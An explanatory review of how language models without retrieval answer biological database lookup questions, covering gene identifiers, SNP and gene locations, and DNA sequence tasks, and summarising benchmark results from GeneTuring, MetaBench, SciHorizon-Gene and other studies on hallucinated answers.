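# Hallucinated Answers to Biological Database Questions from Language Models without Retrieval

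## What a lookup question asks of a model that cannot look anything up

Biologists keep much of their field's factual detail in public databases, including each gene's official symbol, its identifier in each catalogue, and its position on a chromosome. A lookup question is one that people normally answer by reading such a record or running a search program. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, often answer these questions even without a database to consult. In these cases, they frequently give a specific, confident identifier or location that is wrong, which researchers call a hallucination. The same model may handle other biological questions well, so an explanation has to start with what each question requires and what information the model has.

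### How a model produces an answer

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Starting with the user's prompt, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. It does this using its weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) that training has adjusted. A program then picks one token, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *GeneGPT*, present this loop as a short algorithm, with an extra step that lets their system call a database. If the program always picks the most probable token, the same prompt gives more or less the same answer every time. If it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, the answer can differ between runs.

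The basic generation loop does not compare the growing answer with a record. Suppose the text so far ends in "ENSG", the opening of a human gene identifier in the Ensembl database. Digits nearly always follow those letters, so the model will produce digits. Training may have made the right digits far more probable than any others, or it may have left many digits about equally probable, and a reader cannot tell which from the finished identifier.

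Direct prompting means asking a model a question with no web search, database, code execution or supplied documents. The answer has to come from the weights and the prompt. Many chat products can now search the web, so direct prompting is as much a test condition as a way people use models. General benchmarks use it too. One part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark of factual accuracy, includes only questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, so that a model without web access was probably trained on each answer. The answer to a biological lookup question may not be in the training data, because a record can exist in a database and almost nowhere else.

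### What the databases hold

DNA is a long chain of four bases, written A, C, G and T. A gene is a stretch of DNA that cells use to make a protein or a working RNA molecule. TP53 is one of the most studied genes. MedlinePlus' *TP53 gene* explains that its protein restrains cell division, which is why biologists class the gene as a tumor suppressor.

TP53 is a gene symbol. The HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee (HGNC) approves symbols for human genes, each with a longer name and a number. For TP53, these are "tumor protein p53" and HGNC:11998. Seal, Braschi and colleagues (2025), in *Genenames.org*, counted 44,476 named genes in September 2025, of which 19,294 code for proteins. The symbol is a clue to the name, but the number carries no information about the gene. The number is permanent, so when the committee renamed the gene C9orf64 as QNG1, its identifier remained HGNC:28144.

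Ensembl's own catalogue lists TP53 as ENSG00000141510. The Ensembl Fungi help page *I have an Ensembl ID, what can I tell about it* explains how to read such a code: ENS marks the database, G means gene, and the absence of a species code between them means human. The eleven digits contain no information about the gene; according to Ensembl's *Stable IDs*, software generates the identifiers when the database first annotates a species. Anyone who has seen the format can therefore write a plausible Ensembl identifier for any human gene without knowing which gene it belongs to.

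People's genomes also differ at many single positions, where one person has, say, an A and another a G. Biologists call such a position a single nucleotide polymorphism, or SNP, and the dbSNP database gives each one an "rs number". For example, rs1800896 lies in the gene for interleukin 10, a protein that limits damage from inflammation.

Biologists give a gene's position by numbering the bases along each chromosome of a reference genome, a standard sequence for the species. The US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) record *TP53 tumor protein p53* places the gene on chromosome 17 at bases 7,668,421 to 7,687,490 in the reference GRCh38.p14. In another reference, T2T-CHM13v2.0, the gene starts at base 7,572,544, a number nearly 96,000 lower. The question "where is TP53?" therefore has one correct chromosome but several correct base positions, depending on the reference.

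Alignment works in the opposite direction. It takes a stretch of DNA and finds where it matches a reference genome or a collection of sequences. The usual tool is BLAST, a program that returns the most similar sequences in a database. Jin and colleagues mention, for example, the location chr8:7081648–7081782, a run of 135 bases on chromosome 8. A biologist who had only those 135 letters could submit them to BLAST and read the chromosome from the result.

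### Four kinds of question

Jin and colleagues write that language models have done well on biomedical tasks that are "knowledge- or reasoning-intensive" but fail on "data-intensive" ones, which require a model "to precisely store and recite database entries". This difference explains why a model can discuss cancer genetics fluently and still get an identifier wrong. But the "data-intensive" category includes both reciting a record and searching a genome, which make quite different demands on a model. Questions fall into four kinds, depending on what it takes to answer them.

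The answer to "What does TP53 do?" is widely discussed. Models are trained on many wordings of it from textbooks, abstracts and patient leaflets, and any accurate paraphrase counts as correct.

The question "What is the Ensembl identifier of TP53?" has an arbitrary answer. Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *From memorization to generalization*, study similar pairs, such as tremor and its code HP:0001337 in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of the signs of disease. They chose these pairs because the code cannot be inferred from the term. A model must have memorized the pairing, meaning that its weights store that particular link. Gene symbols are easier to infer, and someone who had never seen TP53 could still come close to it from "tumor protein p53". A nearly correct Ensembl identifier is still wrong, because one wrong digit gives the identifier of a different gene or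 of none at all.

A third kind of question requires a calculation on the prompt itself. Cells read a gene's coding sequence in groups of three bases, called codons, and each codon specifies an amino acid or a stop. The sequence ATG GAG GAG, for instance, gives methionine, glutamic acid, glutamic acid. The prompt contains everything needed except a table of the 64 codons, which any biology textbook has. The difficulty is doing every step without a mistake. Shang, Liao and colleagues (2025) describe GeneTuring, a benchmark of 1,600 genomics questions, in *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring*. The benchmark's translation task supplies the coding sequence of a whole human gene and gives credit only for a protein sequence that is correct at every position.

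In GeneTuring's alignment task, the model receives 100 to 150 bases from a random place in the human genome and has to align them; the expected answer is the chromosome. The prompt again contains a sequence, but answering also requires the reference genome, which is billions of bases long, and a way to compare the sequence with it. Shang and colleagues infer from the outputs of the commercial models they tested that these models have no built-in access to a complete reference. Jin and colleagues call alignment easy with BLAST and almost impossible for a model that only generates text. Web search does not help, because search engines do not index stretches of sequence this specific. Even if a model's weights held the whole genome, the model would have to find the match while generating its reply.

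Whether a question asks for something close to general knowledge or for an arbitrary record depends on its subject as well as its wording. "Which gene is this SNP in?" is the first kind of question for a handful of SNPs and the second for nearly all the rest. One of the familiar SNPs is rs1800896, which *HVSnp*, a database of human SNPs linked to viral infections, lists as the most frequently studied SNP for nine viruses. It probably appears alongside interleukin 10 many times in a model's training data. Most rs numbers have no such literature. In 2011, *Challenges in the association of human single nucleotide polymorphism mentions* reported that NCBI linked published articles to 24,079 dbSNP entries, out of more than 63 million.

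Sometimes the wording of a question contains the answer. HGNC placeholder symbols like C9orf64 include the chromosome number, as Seal and colleagues explain, so a model asked which chromosome C9orf64 is on can answer correctly without having stored anything about the gene. A question that uses the gene's new symbol, QNG1, lacks this clue.

### Hallucination, confabulation, error and declining

For lookup questions, the most useful definition of a hallucination is a specific answer, stated as fact, that is false or unsupported. Researchers define the term in different ways. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

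*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example that resembles a database lookup, because a birthday, like an Ensembl number, cannot be inferred from other facts about its owner. The researchers asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

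Kalai and colleagues also point out that not all errors are hallucinations, and misspellings are the obvious example. Misreading the question is another, which Shang and colleagues score separately. They first judge whether a model understood the question, and only then whether its answer was a hallucination. The boundary is less clear for calculations. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3", and they class that as a hallucination even though the word is in the prompt. By their usage, a mistranslated codon could count too.

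Declining means saying that one does not know or cannot do the task. Shang and colleagues call this "incapacity awareness". In one of their examples, Gemini Advanced was asked which organism a piece of DNA came from and replied that the short sequence alone was not enough to tell.

Two groups use "confabulation" for nearly opposite things. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a confabulation as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that fixes the random draws). For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right mutant of the protein KRAS and sometimes a wrong one. The definition excludes the consistent mistakes a model makes after training on text that contains the same mistakes.

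Kim and colleagues reserve "confabulation" for errors that persist however the question is worded. They put the same question to a model in many equivalent phrasings, with different instructions and sampling settings. If the first answer is wrong but any other is right, they call the error a "semantic illusion", since the model evidently could produce the fact. If every answer is wrong and at least one expresses uncertainty, they record expressed uncertainty, which they do not count as hallucination. If every answer is wrong and none expresses uncertainty, they call the error a confabulation. So a wrong first answer about sotorasib, followed by a right one on another run, is a confabulation for Farquhar and colleagues and a semantic illusion for Kim and colleagues, even though Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. "Hallucination" is the safer general word, with "confabulation" kept for cases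 where it is clear whose definition applies.

A single question, "What is the Ensembl gene identifier of TP53?", shows how the labels fall:

| What the model replies | How to classify it |
|---|---|
| ENSG00000141510 | Correct, whether from memory or by luck |
| ENSG and eleven wrong digits, with no caveat | Hallucination |
| A different wrong identifier on each run | Hallucination; a confabulation for Farquhar and colleagues |
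| The same wrong identifier under every phrasing and setting | Hallucination; a confabulation for Kim and colleagues |
| HGNC:11998 | Ordinary error: the right gene in the wrong database |
| A wrong identifier, with a warning that it may be wrong | Expressed uncertainty for Kim and colleagues |
| A statement that it cannot give the identifier without access to Ensembl | Declining |

### What counts as a guess and what as knowledge

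A correct answer can be a lucky guess, which philosophers have long refused to call knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of William, who flips a coin and is sure, for no reason, that it will land tails. If it does, his belief was true, but he did not know. The same entry describes a harder case from Colin Radford. Albert, quizzed on English history, thinks he is guessing when he says that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603. But he also gets most of the other questions right, which suggests that he once learned these facts and still remembers them. Whatever one decides about Albert's beliefs, the evidence that he remembers the facts is his run of correct answers, since neither his sense of guessing nor any single correct answer settles the matter.

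Applying this to language models means choosing how much a model must get right. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) translates five philosophical accounts of knowledge into conditions on a model. According to the paper, much earlier research credited a model with a fact if it completed one sentence correctly. That is too generous, because a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin and a rewording with Hamburg. The strictest definition in the paper requires the model to give the true answer high confidence relative to the alternatives, to accept whatever follows from it and to hold nothing that contradicts it. By that standard, a model that gives ENSG00000141510 for TP53 knows the fact only if it also gives TP53 for ENSG00000141510. That seems too strict here, because a model that succeeds in only one direction has plainly stored something, and a user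 who asked in that direction would get the right record.

Kim and colleagues use a much looser standard, treating knowledge as accessible if any equivalent prompt brings out the right answer. Whether that standard is good enough depends on how many answers are possible. The human genome has 24 distinct chromosomes, counting X and Y. A program that picked one at random on each of 30 independent attempts would name the right one at least once for about 72% of genes (1 − (23/24)³⁰), so it would appear to have accessible knowledge of most of them. Real models do not pick evenly or independently, so the true figure will differ, but the problem remains for any question with few possible answers. It disappears for Ensembl identifiers, because even a guesser given the five zeros that begin TP53's number would face a million combinations for the other six digits.

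For lookup questions, a guess is a specific answer that no stored link to the subject supports, even if it is well formed and correct. It can be an educated guess, shaped by the format of the code or by which answers are common. Knowledge is a correct answer that comes from a stored link. It shows when, across many questions, correct answers survive rewording and repetition at a rate that guessing could not reach. Reading the chromosome off a symbol like C9orf64 is sound inference, so it is neither a guess nor knowledge in this sense, and it is not evidence that the model has stored the record. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of AI search agents, applies similar caution to tests with all tools removed, where a correct answer cannot have come from retrieval but does not prove memorization either. One correct chromosome is very weak evidence of memorization because a model can arrive at it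 in several other ways, whereas there is hardly any other way to get an eleven-digit identifier right.

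## What models answer when asked for identifiers and locations

Researchers can estimate how many records a model has stored by asking it for many identifiers and counting the correct answers. Several groups have run tests like this since 2023. Without tools, the models they tested got nearly all arbitrary identifiers wrong, although some could often name a gene involved in a disease.

### How GeneTuring tests names and locations

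The GeneTuring benchmark has two versions. The 2023 version had 12 tasks with 50 questions each. Jin and colleagues used nine of those tasks and listed the scores of five models without tools alongside those of their own system. The 2025 version, by Shang and colleagues, has 16 tasks with 100 questions each. They ran it on ten configurations, recorded three answers to each question from every configuration, and scored all 48,000 answers by hand. Six configurations had no outside help: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Claude 3.5, Gemini Advanced, and two smaller models trained on biomedical papers, BioGPT and BioMedLM. The other four could search the web or call NCBI's databases.

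Five of the tasks concern names and locations:

- Gene alias: given an unofficial or outdated name, give the official symbol. For C9orf64, the answer would be QNG1.
- Gene name conversion: given an Ensembl identifier, give the symbol.
- Gene location: given a symbol, name the chromosome.
- SNP location: given an rs number, name the chromosome.
- Gene–SNP association: given an rs number, name the associated gene.

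The tasks use genes and SNPs sampled at random from NCBI's files and from GENCODE, the catalogue of human genes that Ensembl uses. A random sample is much harder than textbook examples, especially for SNPs. In most of these tasks, the right symbol or chromosome earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. The alias task allows partial credit, so a model that offers two symbols, one of them correct, gets half a point.

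### Scores without tools

The 2023 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were as follows. The last two rows are about what genes do.

| Task | GPT-2 | BioGPT | BioMedLM | GPT-3 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene alias | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Gene name conversion | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gene location | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| SNP location | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
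| Gene–SNP association | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gene–disease association | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Protein-coding genes | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.54 |

All five models scored zero on Ensembl identifiers and on the genes associated with SNPs. Their scores on SNP location were about what picking chromosomes at random would give. They did slightly better on gene location and aliases, but scored no higher than 0.12 on either.

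GPT-4o, a much stronger model, did no better on the most arbitrary task. Shang and colleagues found that without web access it got 99% of the Ensembl conversions and almost all SNP locations wrong. Claude 3.5 and Gemini Advanced performed about as well overall. The Gemini result is a little less certain as a test of direct prompting because the researchers used its website, while they reached GPT-4o and Claude through an API (a programming interface), which gives a tester more control.

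The scores for gene function are very different. The protein-coding task is a yes-or-no question, so guessing accounts for much of GPT-3's 0.70. Gene–disease association is more informative because the model has to name genes from among thousands, and its score is the share of the correct genes it mentions. GPT-3 and ChatGPT found about a third of them. Jin and colleagues suggest that this is because training data includes a lot of text about what genes do.

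But the comparison is not entirely fair, because the two tasks ask about different genes. The disease questions come from OMIM, a catalogue of inherited disorders, so each gene has at least some literature linking it to a disease. The conversion task uses random protein-coding genes, many of which are obscure. The gap between 0.34 and zero could come from the choice of genes as well as the kind of fact.

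### The same protein, with and without a usable name

Saadi and Wang (2026), in *Same Molecule, Different Knowledge*, ran a better-controlled comparison. They asked models for the official gene symbol of human proteins, and varied only whether the prompt gave the protein's full name or its accession in UniProt, the main protein database. An accession is an arbitrary code such as P04637, which identifies the protein made from the TP53 gene. They tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (adjustable weights), one on 16,388 proteins and the others on 1,000.

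Four of the five models gave the correct gene symbol 52% to 67% of the time when given the protein's name, while the fifth managed only 19%. All five scored 0.0% when given the accession instead. Part of the success with names is probably inference, since a protein's name often resembles its gene symbol. Accessions contain no such clue, and the models had apparently memorized almost none of the accession-symbol pairings.

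Saadi and Wang also asked the models where in the cell each protein is found. Given only the accession, no model was right more than 24% of the time, while always answering with the most common location would have scored 27% to 29%. When the prompt also included the gene symbol, the four stronger models did about as well as with the symbol alone. These models had therefore stored facts about many of the proteins but did not retrieve them from the accession alone.

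In another test, the prompt paired an accession with the wrong gene symbol, and the same four models repeated the wrong symbol in 85% to 99% of cases. This is weaker evidence because the prompt presented the false pairing as true, and a model that had stored the correct one might still have repeated the wrong symbol.

### From a name to an identifier

These tests all start from a code, but biologists often need to find one, for example when they have a list of gene symbols and a program accepts only Ensembl identifiers. In *Multiple Confabulations Found in Bioinformatics Tasks*, Forero (2026) gave lists of random genes to the free versions of six chatbots in January 2025 (Gemini 1.5 Flash, ChatGPT with GPT-4o mini, Grok 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V3). On average, the chatbots gave the correct Ensembl identifier for 5% of the human genes, their worst result on any task that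 all six attempted. They also did poorly on mouse genes and on converting the codes of Affymetrix probes (the sensors on a chip that measures gene activity) to gene symbols.

The human test covered 100 genes, so 5% means about 30 correct answers out of 600. That is far too low for a conversion tool but much higher than guessing would produce. The chatbots must have stored some pairings, unless they found the answers online. Forero used their public websites, where a tester has limited control over whether a chatbot searches the web.

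The 5% figure is also rough. Forero chose the sample sizes for convenience and describes the study as exploratory, and two of the other tasks had five items each. The test is too small to rank the chatbots reliably, and the paid versions might have done better.

The same chatbots generally did well when Forero asked for the mouse counterparts of human genes. This is much easier than other conversions between catalogues because the mouse symbol is usually the human one in lower case after the first letter (CREB1 becomes Creb1). A model can get most of these right by applying that rule.

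*MetaBench* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a larger test, found even lower scores. It tested 25 models on metabolites, the small molecules that cells make and break down. The databases KEGG, HMDB and ChEBI give the same metabolite different codes. The researchers drew 1,000 pairs from a conversion table with 130,005 entries. Each pair matched a code with another code or a name, and the models had to supply one when given the other. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best score, 0.87%, and GPT-5 scored 0.47%. In one example, none of 11 models gave the correct KEGG code for HMDB0004148.

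The models did far better on multiple-choice questions about metabolites, where Claude Sonnet 4 scored 61% and GPT-5 scored 60.5%. Those questions have four options, so guessing alone earns 25%, and the scores are not directly comparable with those for identifiers. How each score changes with model size is more informative. Between the versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion and 27 billion parameters, the multiple-choice score rose from 29% to 56%, while the identifier score rose from 0.47% to 0.70%, or two or three more correct answers per thousand. Larger models had evidently learned more about metabolites without learning many more of their codes. Lu and colleagues switched off the models' "thinking" modes, in which a model works through a problem before answering, but that probably matters little for arbitrary codes.

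### Wrong identifiers that belong to other genes

If a model had learned only the format of Ensembl identifiers, most of its answers would match no gene at all. Forero found something different. Most of the wrong identifiers belonged to other genes, and only some did not exist. These are examples from the test on human genes:

| Gene | Chatbot | Answer | What the answer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAT1 | Gemini | ENSG00000138668 | Identifier of HNRNPD |
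| ZNF267 | Grok | ENSG00000169194 | Identifier of IL13 |
| TSPAN16 | Claude | ENSG00000177697 | Identifier of CD151 |
| ANKS6 | ChatGPT | ENSG00000108779 | Does not exist |
| MAP1LC3C | DeepSeek | ENSG00000162339 | Does not exist |
| SPNS3 | Llama | "Not found" | The correct identifier is ENSG00000182557 |

Forero selected these to illustrate the different kinds of error, so they do not show how common each kind is.

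A model is unlikely to hit a real gene by chance, because few of the possible numbers are in use. The numbers in the table all begin with five zeros, which leaves a million possibilities. The 44,476 officially named human genes would take up about 4% of them. Ensembl lists more genes than that, but fewer than 100,000, so a model that wrote six random digits after the zeros would name a nonexistent gene more than nine times out of ten.

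Models probably guess more narrowly than that. TP53's number and the six in the table all lie between 108,779 and 182,557, and a model could easily learn that well-known genes tend to have numbers below 200,000. If all 19,294 protein-coding genes had numbers below 200,000, they would fill about 10% of that range. A model that guessed from the more crowded stretches would give a real gene's number more often, but most of its wrong answers would belong to real genes only if those stretches were more than half full.

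It seems more likely that the chatbots often reproduced whole identifiers from their training data. Most of the wrong identifiers belonged to other genes, a share well above what these estimates would predict for random digits. Forero does not give the exact share, so a proper statistical test is not possible.

This would mean that a model can store an identifier without storing which gene it belongs to. To write ENSG00000138668, a model only needs to have learned that these digits tend to follow one another, which it could learn from data files that repeat the identifier many times, whatever appears next to it. To answer a question about ACAT1 correctly, it must also have learned to link that symbol to one identifier among thousands. If that link is weak or missing, the model can instead write an identifier that is familiar for other reasons.

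Individual errors may have other explanations. CD151 belongs to the tetraspanins, the same protein family as TSPAN16, and one of its older names is TSPAN24. Claude may have loosely associated the identifier with that family without linking it to the correct gene. The error could also be a coincidence, since the other two mix-ups in the table involve genes with no obvious connection. Because Forero supplied genes in lists, a chatbot might sometimes have put a correct identifier on the wrong line.

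Asking the same chatbot for the identifier of HNRNPD would help separate these possibilities. If it returns ENSG00000138668, it has stored the right pairing and wrongly extended it to ACAT1. If it returns a different identifier, it has stored the string but not the pairing. Forero's study did not include this check.

Real but wrong answers are also much less informative when a model is asked for gene symbols. Symbols are short and common in scientific writing, so a model that guesses will nearly always write a real one. When Forero gave the chatbots Affymetrix codes and asked for gene symbols, the wrong answers included RPL7 and CXCR4, which are real genes too. The same applies to GeneTuring's conversion task, which asks for symbols.

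Checking that an identifier exists catches only some errors. It would catch the one for ANKS6 but not the one for ACAT1, where the user would have to look up the identifier and see that it belongs to a different gene. The check can also make an identifier from the training data look invented. For the mouse gene Adamts17, DeepSeek gave an identifier that Ensembl has since retired, and it may well have been in the training data.

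### Choosing from a list of options

Scores are much higher when the model can choose from a list. *SciHorizon-Gene* (Huang, Long and colleagues, 2026) built a benchmark from NCBI's gene records, the Gene Ontology (a standard vocabulary for what genes do) and paper abstracts. It contains more than 540,000 questions about more than 190,000 human genes, including many provisional entries that have no official name. The researchers tested 27 models on a sample of 2,710 questions. Models sometimes favor an option because of its position, so the researchers repeated each multiple-choice question with the correct option in every position, for a total of 9,010 prompts per model. The models saw no worked examples.

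There are eight types of question. The table shows scores out of 100 for four of them, and the average over all eight.

| Model | Full name | Synonyms | Chromosome | Gene type | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.7 | 83.9 | 53.5 | 73.9 | 61.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.1 | 87.9 | 47.9 | 74.2 | 59.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 82.5 | 44.9 | 64.8 | 58.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 62.7 | 75.0 | 38.1 | 73.2 | 57.0 |
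| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 84.6 | 56.2 | 69.7 | 56.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.6 | 60.6 | 14.0 | 63.3 | 45.8 |
| BioMistral-7B | 32.4 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 29.6 | 33.6 |

GPT-5 had the best overall score of the 27, at 61.9. The score averages accuracy on some question types with measures of partial overlap on others, and it includes a fluency score for written summaries of a gene's function, so it is not the percentage of questions answered correctly.

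These results do not contradict the near-zero scores for identifiers. A multiple-choice question includes the correct answer, so the model only has to recognize it or rule out the alternatives. None of the eight question types asks for an arbitrary code. Huang and colleagues also note that a model may be able to answer the questions on synonyms and full names from the wording.

A gene's chromosome is harder to infer from its symbol than its name is, and most models did worse on chromosomes. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-4o scored higher than GPT-5, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat Claude 4.5 Sonnet by almost ten points. One possible reason is that the benchmark includes genes with no recorded location, for which the correct choice is "no right answer". GPT-4o was the best of the leading models at avoiding made-up answers to these questions, so its lead may partly reflect caution rather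 than better recall of locations.

Extra training on biomedical text did not help much either. BioMistral-7B, built on the general model Mistral-7B, scored 33.6 overall, against 34.0 for the original. MedGemma-27B scored 41.3, well below Gemma 3 27B's 47.8. Huang and colleagues suggest that papers and clinical notes contain few of the structured details found in gene records. This fits the GeneTuring results, in which BioGPT and BioMedLM, both trained on biomedical literature, could not convert a single Ensembl identifier.

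### Results for more recent models

Abdelsalam, El-Safty and colleagues (2026), in *GeneGenie*, asked six models without tools the 1,600 GeneTuring questions. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, answering 253 correctly (15.8%). This total covers all 16 tasks, including DNA sequence questions and requests for computer code, so it is a weak measure of accuracy on names and locations.

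It is probably also too low, because Abdelsalam and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the reference, and they note that models often added extra words to answers that were otherwise right. Shang and colleagues scored answers by hand and could accept a correct answer in any wording, so the two sets of results do not show whether models improved between 2024 and 2025.

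The DeepAutonomy Team's *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) includes the newest models with a published score on database questions. It describes a system that gives language models access to biological tools, and lists GPT-5.4, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models the team used. Four language models without the system averaged 3.13% on the DbQA2 question set.

DbQA2 is part of *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of practical research skills. DbQA2 has 86 questions about 43 biological data sources, and the model has to write each answer itself. Laurent and colleagues chose obscure details so that a model could not rely on what it had learned in training. The low average confirms that these models have not memorized the databases as a whole, but a model could fail nearly all of DbQA2 and still know the Ensembl identifiers of a few hundred famous genes.

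The results for individual tasks come from older models. The 99% error rate on Ensembl conversion comes from a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and Forero's 5% comes from the free chatbots available in January 2025. The newest models in the metabolite and multiple-choice tests are GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, both from 2025. Later models may have stored more pairings, particularly for well-known genes.

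## What models do with raw DNA sequences

Biologists also ask about DNA sequences, from a pattern of six bases to the full coding sequence of a gene. Language models without tools often fail at these questions, whether the answer requires a genome or only a rule applied to the prompt. They do better at identifying what type of DNA a sequence is, since rough patterns in the letters partly indicate the type.

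### How BLAST places a sequence

BLAST finds where a 120-base fragment of human DNA comes from in four steps:

1. It cuts the query into every overlapping "word" of a fixed length, often 11 letters, and builds an index of where each word starts. A 120-base query contains 110 such words.
2. It scans the genome for exact copies of those words. Each copy is a seed, meaning a place where the query might belong.
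3. It extends each seed in both directions, comparing the query with the genome letter by letter. A match adds to the score and a mismatch subtracts from it. If the score falls too far below its best value, the program abandons that seed.
4. It ranks the surviving matches by score and reports their positions, with an estimate of how many equally good matches chance alone would produce in a database of that size.

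Most seeds match by chance. There are about 4.2 million possible 11-letter words, so in a random text as long as the human genome (about 3.1 billion bases), each word would occur roughly 740 times. The 110 words would produce about 81,000 false seeds. At a false seed, the next letter matches only about a quarter of the time, so if a match adds 1 point and a mismatch subtracts 2, the score soon falls. At the true location, all 120 letters match and the score reaches 120. The real genome also contains many repeated stretches, so a few queries fit several places equally well.

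A language model may be able to describe this procedure, but carrying it out requires the text of the genome with a position for every base. A model cannot scan its weights the way BLAST scans a file. It could still name the right chromosome if training had linked that sequence, or a recognizable part of it, to the chromosome's name. That would be like recall of an Ensembl identifier, and it would have to work for a fragment from anywhere in the genome.

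### How DNA reaches the model

A program called a tokenizer splits the DNA in a prompt into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the model does not receive it one letter at a time. Developers usually build that vocabulary by merging letters that often occur together in ordinary text and computer code. DNA has no spaces or words, so the tokenizer cuts it into pieces of uneven length that may not line up with codons. The sequence ATGGAGGAG might become ATG, GAG and GAG in one prompt, and AT, GG, AGG and AG in another where different letters come before it.

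*GenomeQA*, a benchmark of questions about raw DNA (Long, Hou and colleagues, 2026), reports that two-option questions averaged 61 Llama 4 tokens when they contained 100 bases, and 402 or 419, depending on the task, when they contained 1,000. The difference implies about one token for every 2.6 bases, so a 120-base fragment would reach the model as roughly 46 tokens.

The model receives each token as a number and has to learn from examples which letters it stands for. The same stretch of DNA can also be split into different tokens in different prompts, which makes it harder to recognize. Tokenization probably contributes to some of the errors below, but none of these studies varied only the tokenizer, so how much it contributes is unknown.

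### Questions that need a genome

Besides alignment, two GeneTuring tasks require a genome to answer. In the species task, the model must name the organism that a fragment of 100 to 150 bases came from. The fragments come from seven genomes (human, mouse, rat, chicken, zebrafish, a roundworm and yeast), and a correct but broader answer earns half a point. The extraction task is the reverse of alignment: the model receives a position and must give the bases there.

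Models without tools could not do the alignment, species or extraction tasks. Shang and colleagues report accuracy near zero on alignment and species for BioGPT, BioMedLM, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5, while other models returned a message that they could not complete those two tasks. Only the systems connected to NCBI's databases succeeded at extraction.

The extraction result is the weakest evidence of what models have memorized. The prompt begins with an instruction to use the NCBI database, which a model without tools cannot do. It also gives coordinates without naming the reference genome they belong to. A model that had memorized some human DNA might still fail because it had never learned which coordinates match which sequences.

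The species task is hard even though genomes differ in their overall letter patterns, because 100 to 150 bases is a small sample and six of the seven species are animals. Mouse and rat DNA are particularly alike. Models do much better when they get 1,000 bases and only have to tell broad groups apart, as the GenomeQA results below show.

### Questions that need only a rule

On GeneTuring's translation task, Claude 3.5 without tools and GPT-4o with web access had the highest accuracy of the ten configurations. Claude must therefore have got at least some complete protein sequences right, whereas no model without tools gave a fully correct answer on the extraction task.

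A translation earns credit only if every amino acid is correct. If a model translates each codon correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, the probability that it translates a protein of n amino acids correctly is pⁿ. The TP53 protein has 393 amino acids. A model that is right on 99% of codons would get the whole protein right about 2% of the time, and one that is right on 99.9% would do so about 68% of the time. A model can therefore score low on this task while applying the genetic code almost perfectly.

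A model can also produce a correct protein from memory. TP53 is so well known that a model might identify the gene from its first few codons and reproduce the standard protein. A tester could check by changing one codon in the middle of the sequence to encode a different amino acid. A model that translates the sequence would include the new amino acid, while one that relies on memory would give the standard protein.

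Recitation is much less likely with the short random sequences that Forero used. One task was to simulate bisulfite conversion, a chemical treatment that makes ordinary cytosine (C) read as thymine (T). Forero's correct answers change every C to T and leave the other letters alone. Here is one of Gemini's mistakes:

| | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Input | TAC GCG ATC GTG GCA ATT |
| Correct answer | TAT GTG ATT GTG GTA ATT |
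| Gemini's answer | TAT GCG ATC GTG GGA ATT |

The input has four Cs. Gemini changed the first correctly, left the second and third as they were, and turned the fourth into a G.

Methylation might explain the two Cs that Gemini left unchanged. In real DNA, a methylated C resists the treatment, and in human cells most methylated Cs are followed by a G. The first three Cs in the input are all followed by a G, so a correct answer for methylated DNA would leave them unchanged. But Gemini changed the first one, and the treatment doesn't turn a C into a G, whether or not it is methylated.

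Llama's mistake on another sequence looks more like a different reading of the task. Given ACG CGG GCA CGG CTG TAA, it changed only the C in GCA. Forero's rule changes all five Cs, so by that rule Llama missed four. If the Cs before a G are methylated and therefore stay unchanged, it missed only the C in CTG.

Forero also asked how changing one base of a codon affects the amino acid. GTG to ATG changes valine to methionine, but ChatGPT answered glutamic acid to lysine. TCC to TAC changes serine to tyrosine, but Claude answered proline to glutamine. Each wrong answer would be correct for the same change at the same position in a different codon (GAG to AAG for ChatGPT, CCA to CAA for Claude). Perhaps the chatbots applied the genetic code correctly but to the wrong codon. Two examples are too few to rule out coincidence, and each model answered only five questions of each type. But the errors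 show that chatbots of early 2025 could fail on sequences of 3 to 18 letters, even though all the data they needed was in the prompt or any biology textbook.

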